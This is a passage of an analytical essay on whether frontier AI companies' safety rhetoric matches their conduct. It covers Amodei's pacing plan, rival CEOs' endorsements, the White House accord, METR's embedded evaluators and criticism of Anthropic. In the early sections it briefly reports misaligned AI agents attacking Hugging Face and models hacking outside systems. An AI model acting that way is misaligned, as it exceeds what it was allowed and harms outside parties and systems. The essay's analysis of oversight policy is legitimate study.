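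His descriptions of OpenAI and Anthropic point to different explanations. He wrote that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*), which resembles the half-belief that Yudkowsky and Soares suspect. Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible. This is the "better us than them" argument, which he had stopped accepting. Coxon also told Axios that there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that it could help to justify pushing ahead. If so, Anthropic's staff sincerely believed the strategic argument, but the company's position also encouraged them to believe it.

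Researchers had resigned over safety before, including several from OpenAI in 2024. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable departures or mass statements since 2023. This time, two people who still worked at Anthropic supported much of what their former colleague had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

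Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that companies carry on anyway because they are under commercial pressure and fear "less responsible" competitors. He gave both the financial and the strategic explanation without ranking them. An insider who names money as well as rivals is more believable than a company that names only rivals, because admitting a financial motive does not help his employer.

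Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. If Marks is right, this is the reverse of the pattern at NASA and counts heavily against structural secrecy as an explanation for why companies keep scaling. Coxon added that executives soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express the same fears in private, so any concealment would be from the public and not from the people who decide.

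Leaders could still miss particular faults, as OpenAI's apparently did when its agents began using a message board. But on September 29, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. This weakened the case for structural secrecy even at OpenAI, because executives must have received the warnings to brush them aside. If the report is accurate, production pressure or normalization would explain their response better than a lack of information.

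### Amodei's plan

Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

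Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that they had. He said this pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the three steps he proposed.

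1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, including offices, badges and laptops. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
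3. Democratic governments negotiate with authoritarian ones. The easiest agreement would ban narrow uses such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

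Outside evaluators matter to the strategic explanation because a company that wants to slow down with its rivals must be able to see what those rivals are doing. Amodei called the first step the key to verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic let evaluators in before its competitors did, as one would expect of a company willing to hold back if others would. Doing so was also a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

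Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, or unrestrained Chinese projects would overtake them. The blogger mtslive writes in *America First* that Chinese models are only months behind the frontier. A lead of six months, for example, would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. He would need either an agreement with China, the hardest step in his plan, or a much larger lead.

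Amodei also has reasons for continuing that don't depend on rivals. He opened the essay with the diseases AI might cure, and wrote that his father had died of one for which a cure arrived a few years later. In his second essay, published on November 30, he gave three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first depends on what others do, so if every competitor stopped, the other two would still be reasons to build, though probably more slowly. The strategic explanation can therefore account for Anthropic's speed better than for its decision to build AI at all.

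### Nine hours of agreement

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12. An hour later Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier appeals, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed work.

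Three leaders posted short messages supporting a fourth leader's essay, and none of the messages defined "slow" or set a date. Berkowitz loosely described this as the four biggest AI companies endorsing a slower pace. The day was still remarkable because each leader had cited rivals as a reason not to stop, and those rivals now all favored slowing down.

Altman went further than the others in one respect. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised OpenAI would have them too. He also said the company did not need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Outsiders could hold him to that, since he had ruled out two of the usual reasons for delay.

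OpenAI's other conduct was harder to reconcile with his support. On September 6 its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Nine days earlier, Nolan reports, OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. The warning and the training run are compatible if "much longer" means months, but then the warning didn't limit what the company was doing at the time. Pachocki also argued that more powerful AI is needed to make future AI safe, which would be a reason to keep scaling even if all the rivals stopped.

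Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. This lobbying counts against the strategic explanation in OpenAI's case, because a company that needs to verify its rivals' restraint would normally want audits that apply to all of them. But the lobbying isn't conclusive evidence, since companies sometimes oppose a law because it is badly written.

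In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned Anthropic's position too. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. A company in first place has a selfish reason to favor a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position. That motive fits the financial and strategic explanations equally well, but it does not explain why Musk agreed, since his company was behind.

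### The obstacles

Late that same Saturday David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would show that they wanted regulatory capture or were running "an election-season psyop". Congressional elections were 51 days away. Sacks was a hostile critic who thought slowing down would help China, but his test resembles the one that the strategic explanation implies. It is too strict in one way, because a company that refuses to slow down alone may still be sincere about slowing down together with others. Several things made a joint slowdown difficult.

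One was antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. On September 21 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI) of illegally coordinating to slow AI development in a way that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Whatever its merits, the suit gave company lawyers a good reason to object to any private deal about training schedules. A company could still slow down by itself or give evaluators access.

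The White House was a bigger obstacle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day Coxon resigned that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". On September 29, Trump had six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his new official term for AI) instead of organizing a slowdown. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

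The accord does not limit the pace of development or create legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

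Yet the same administration had slowed individual companies down. During the summer it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government therefore had the power to impose a delay, but it was unwilling to coordinate one among the companies and check that everybody complied.

China gave both the White House and the companies a reason to hurry. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had written that America's main task was to "avoid squandering our advantage". mtslive argues that slowing down is less dangerous than it looks, because Chinese developers borrow from American models and would probably slow down too. The example is Kimi K3, a Chinese model that probably learned something from the outputs of American ones. The argument is plausible for companies that are catching up, but nobody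 knows how much they depend on borrowing, and Chinese researchers have also invented techniques that American companies now use. In late September the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded the hotline, though it does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

The companies had also made a slowdown harder by deciding to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June. In its leaked prospectus, the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. The warning was partly a legal precaution, because companies must disclose serious risks before they sell shares. New shareholders would expect growth, and a long pause would be much harder to explain to the whole market than to a few private investors.

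### What the companies did by early December

Anthropic kept the promise it could keep on its own. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

METR published its first results three weeks later. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. By publishing this disagreement with the company they were inspecting, the evaluators did what Amodei said he wanted.

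The arrangement also showed how competition hinders verification. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's reports. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason, and METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. But a rival deciding whether to match Anthropic's restraint would have to trust much of METR's assessment without seeing the evidence.

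Anthropic also slowed some of its own work. It postponed its next training run from November to January and adopted the 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on more capable AI. Amodei called the wait an experiment and a "first small step" and said it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He proposed that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days by law, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. The longer wait roughly fits the strategic explanation, which implies that a company will accept more delay when its competitors must accept it too.

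Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is absurdly little. He had already compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when one needs to stop the car. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from extremely dangerous ones. At 14 days each, the waits would total 12 weeks. The criticism is fair as a judgment of whether the delay makes the world safe. The six-week postponement is stronger evidence of motive, because it used up a good part of the usual lead between American companies.

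It is less clear that the delay cost shareholders anything. Parekh reports that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence because prices move for many reasons. But investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster, so it was a smaller sacrifice than it might appear.

OpenAI's clearest concession was to postpone its own public share sale. Safety may not have been the only reason, because Nolan had reported three days before Altman's announcement that the sale was already slipping towards 2027. The delay spared OpenAI the pressure of public markets for a while but did not reduce its need for money. By the end of September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At its developer conference that month it introduced products meant to make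 AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses, which according to PBS also covered some evaluations, came before the September endorsements. Anthropic's postponement of a training run is the only one after September 12 with a published length. There is no public sign that Google DeepMind or xAI delayed a training run, or that any two companies agreed on a limit. The regular meetings promised in the White House accord are the nearest thing to a shared body, but they had produced no public standard on the pace of development by early December.

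The companies kept releasing new models. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 by July, and it followed with Astra in early September and Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, by mid-November. Google DeepMind sped up its releases. On November 18 it released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Musk, who had written that Amodei was right, predicted on November 10 that his next model would overtake one of Anthropic's best within two or three months, as IBTimes UK reported.

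Release dates are an imperfect measure of how fast a company is training. A model that came out in October may have finished most of its training before anyone endorsed a slowdown, and several of these were smaller or cheaper versions of existing models. A company can also stop releasing models and speed up its research in private, which would make the danger harder to see. Outsiders would not have known about Anthropic's postponed training run or its 14-day wait if the company had not announced them. Twelve weeks is also a short time to change the course of a training program. The releases therefore do not prove that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI ignored their leaders' words, but they are not evidence that the companies acted on them either.

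How much this counts against the strategic explanation depends on whether the companies ever had a real chance to slow down together. Four leaders agreed publicly, but they had no government to enforce a deal and no assurance about China. Someone who sincerely believed the "better us than them" argument could reasonably have kept going. But that person could also have taken easy preparatory steps right away, such as inviting inspectors, publishing training delays, or stating what they would do if the others slowed down. Anthropic did the first two. The other three companies have done much less in public, so the evidence for the strategic explanation in their case is mainly what their leaders say.

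### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic nonetheless drew the harshest criticism. On November 18, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 warning about extinction Amodei had signed, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop the promise to pause. The signers included Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

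Anthropic's leaders warn about a technology while trying to build it first, so the charge of inconsistency is accurate as a description. But the "better us than them" argument recommends doing both, so the statement does not show that they are insincere or greedy. It does show that many people who share their fear, or at least take it seriously, reject their conclusion. It is unclear whether the criticism changed anything. Amodei announced the training delay twelve days later, but the company had planned to start that training in November and may have postponed it before the statement appeared.

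In his November 30 essay, which may or may not have been a response to the statement, Amodei denied that his "race to the top" means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He gave hiring as an example of how it works. When somebody takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, but had also made many mistakes.

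Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. This helps explain how someone can put the chance of disaster as high as 25% and still keep working on AI, since he thinks his work can lower it. But the people who signed the statement could accept all of that and still object that the risk also depends on how fast developers choose to go, and that Amodei had made that choice for his own company every year since 2021.
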